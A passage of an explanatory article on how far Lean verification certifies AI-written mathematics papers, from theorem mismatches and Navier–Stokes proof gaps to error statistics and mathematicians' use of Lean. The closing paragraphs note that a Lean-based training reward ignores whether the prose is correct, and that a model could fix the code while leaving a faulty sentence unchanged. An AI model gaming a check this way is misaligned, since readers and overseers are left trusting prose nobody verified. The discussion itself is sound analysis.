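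The Lean code for around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished, and points out that the company never claimed the code covered every main theorem.

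A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's standard smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. But the papers also claim that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

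Even when the code states the main theorem, someone has to confirm that the statement is faithful. This can be quick, as it is for one of the October papers, which proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. The check is a huge job for the classification of finite simple groups, which the startup Axiom Math formalized. The statement alone depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. As of November 12, nobody had checked OpenAI's statements systematically either, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

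### The written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

If the Lean statement matches the theorem and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, but the written argument may still differ from the one Lean checked. The best-documented case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Lean has accepted the proof, so the theorem is proved. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code, partly using GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and found steps where the two differ, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong.

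One of these steps solves the equation Nφ = F. Here F is a known smooth function with average zero on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined), and Nφ is the rate of change of φ in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest bound in the Lean code uses the first m + 5.

To see where the 4 comes from, we can write F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of integers k = (k₁, k₂) as its frequency. Solving the equation divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, apart from a constant. This number can be small. For k = (5, −2) it is about 0.07, so the wave becomes about 14 times as large. In general, the wave grows by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ. On the other hand, a bound on m + 4 derivatives of F forces the original waves to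 shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Together, these factors give

(1 + |k|)ᵐ × (1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾ = (1 + |k|)⁻³

In two dimensions, the sum of this over all frequencies is finite because any power above 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result that leaves a fourth power instead of a third, so it requires one more derivative of F.

The paper's bound is therefore slightly stronger than the one Lean checked. It is probably still correct, because the calculation above is standard and the sum converges. F has infinitely many derivatives, so the rest of the proof can presumably use either bound.

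In the other example, both the bound and the argument for it are different. The paper needs to show that two solutions of a certain problem have the same velocity. Along the way, it bounds the effect of the pressure near the edge of a region of size R. Let B measure the difference between the two velocities in that region, and let A measure how steeply the difference varies. With C standing for a constant, the bounds are

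Paper: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree once we multiply out the paper's factor of 1/R. But the paper's bound does not contain A, and Bastounis and colleagues explain that the paper's inequality relating A and B can't remove A from the Lean version. A appears because the Lean proof uses a different method. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler property of the same operators, which requires taking a derivative of the velocity difference, so Lean would have accepted the code even if the paper had misapplied the theorem.

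Lean's acceptance therefore does not certify the written argument. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing the paper's "results" and doesn't mention its arguments, which is compatible with this. Bastounis and colleagues go further, writing that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the prose is correct. That seems too strong, because a fatal flaw in the paper's overall strategy becomes less likely if a Lean proof reaches the same theorem through similar lemmas. Two examples from a paper of more than 120 pages also can't show how common such differences are, although the researchers expect to find more, including in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations.

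As in the elementary examples of mistranslation, a training reward based on this code would have been the same whether or not the written bounds were true.

### Errors in papers with and without Lean code

If formal checking makes papers more rigorous, those with Lean code should contain fewer errors. The October release seems at first to fit this prediction. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after posting them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code, according to Buzzard. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

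The three withdrawals are very weak evidence. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a random paper would more likely than not be in one of those. Three unrelated errors would all be in papers without Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55³), and this outcome is even less surprising because the three withdrawals had a common cause.

Withdrawals are also a poor measure of rigor. If Lean has proved a theorem, finding a false step in the paper would normally lead to a repair instead of a withdrawal, and finding an unjustified step might not lead to any change. Leech and colleagues report that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by October 10. It would be more informative to know what kind of fault each repair fixed and whether the paper had Lean code. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a systematic count of errors in papers with and without Lean code.

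Such a count could still mislead, because OpenAI published formalizations as it obtained them, which probably favored sound proofs in areas that Mathlib covers well. Suppose 10 out of 100 papers contain a flawed argument, and OpenAI formalizes 45 of the 90 sound papers but only 2 of the flawed ones. Then about 4% of the papers with Lean code are flawed, compared with about 15% of the rest, even though using Lean did not change the text of any paper.

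OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, which is a more basic problem. Its announcement gives the computation used, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but does not describe the rewards. The same model wrote all 722 papers, so if Lean-verified rewards improved its writing, they would have affected every paper. Comparing the papers that have Lean code with those that don't could not reveal this effect.

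### Mathematicians who correct papers with Lean

There is better evidence that Lean can improve written proofs when someone applies the corrections to the text. The largest example is Axiom's formalization of a proof about finite simple groups that spans thousands of journal pages. According to Quanta Magazine, Axiom reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They therefore used a different argument in Lean, then wrote a paper explaining the issue and the alternative in ordinary language, which helps readers of the original proof. Their website also has a page of errata.

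The 96 errors show that Lean can expose faults that authors and journal referees missed. But people wrote the papers, and nobody counted the errors that other methods would have found, so the 96 errors don't show that AI proofs need Lean.

Other mathematicians use Lean while they are still working on a paper. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that a paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Verifying parts in Lean gives Taylor and coauthors "checkpoints" that let them take bigger risks. Language models write the Lean code. In early 2026 the group formalized two joint papers within a month, and more than a dozen colleagues have since verified papers of their own.

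The authors still have to read the Lean statements, but this takes much less skill than writing Lean proofs. About ten hours of classes were enough for Taylor. Liehr and colleagues describe how the group practiced by having a language model translate a theorem into Lean twice, once faithfully and once with a subtle error, and then trying to find the error. Checking the statements protects against a wrong theorem, but to improve the written proof's wording, an author must also compare its steps with those of the Lean proof.

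These accounts come from enthusiasts, and measuring the benefit would require counting the faults in drafts before and after formalization. AI can also find errors without Lean. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed the kernels of certain maps. These results don't show how many errors the AI missed.

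In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman compares formal verification to a mechanized skeptic. A mathematician writing a proof tries to anticipate a skeptical reader's objections, and checking the proof in Lean can bring up many of the same ones. But Friedman argues that a Lean certificate is an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism because it shows that the theorem holds without helping readers see why. The author has to help them by answering the objections in the paper.

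A Lean-verified reward gives a model much less help than these mathematicians get. They can see which line failed, find the matching sentence and rewrite it. A whole-proof reward depends only on whether the proof passed. A developer could imitate the mathematicians by having the model revise its prose after each failure in Lean, then training it on the revised proofs. But someone would have to check that the model had corrected the prose, because it could fix the code and leave the faulty sentence unchanged.
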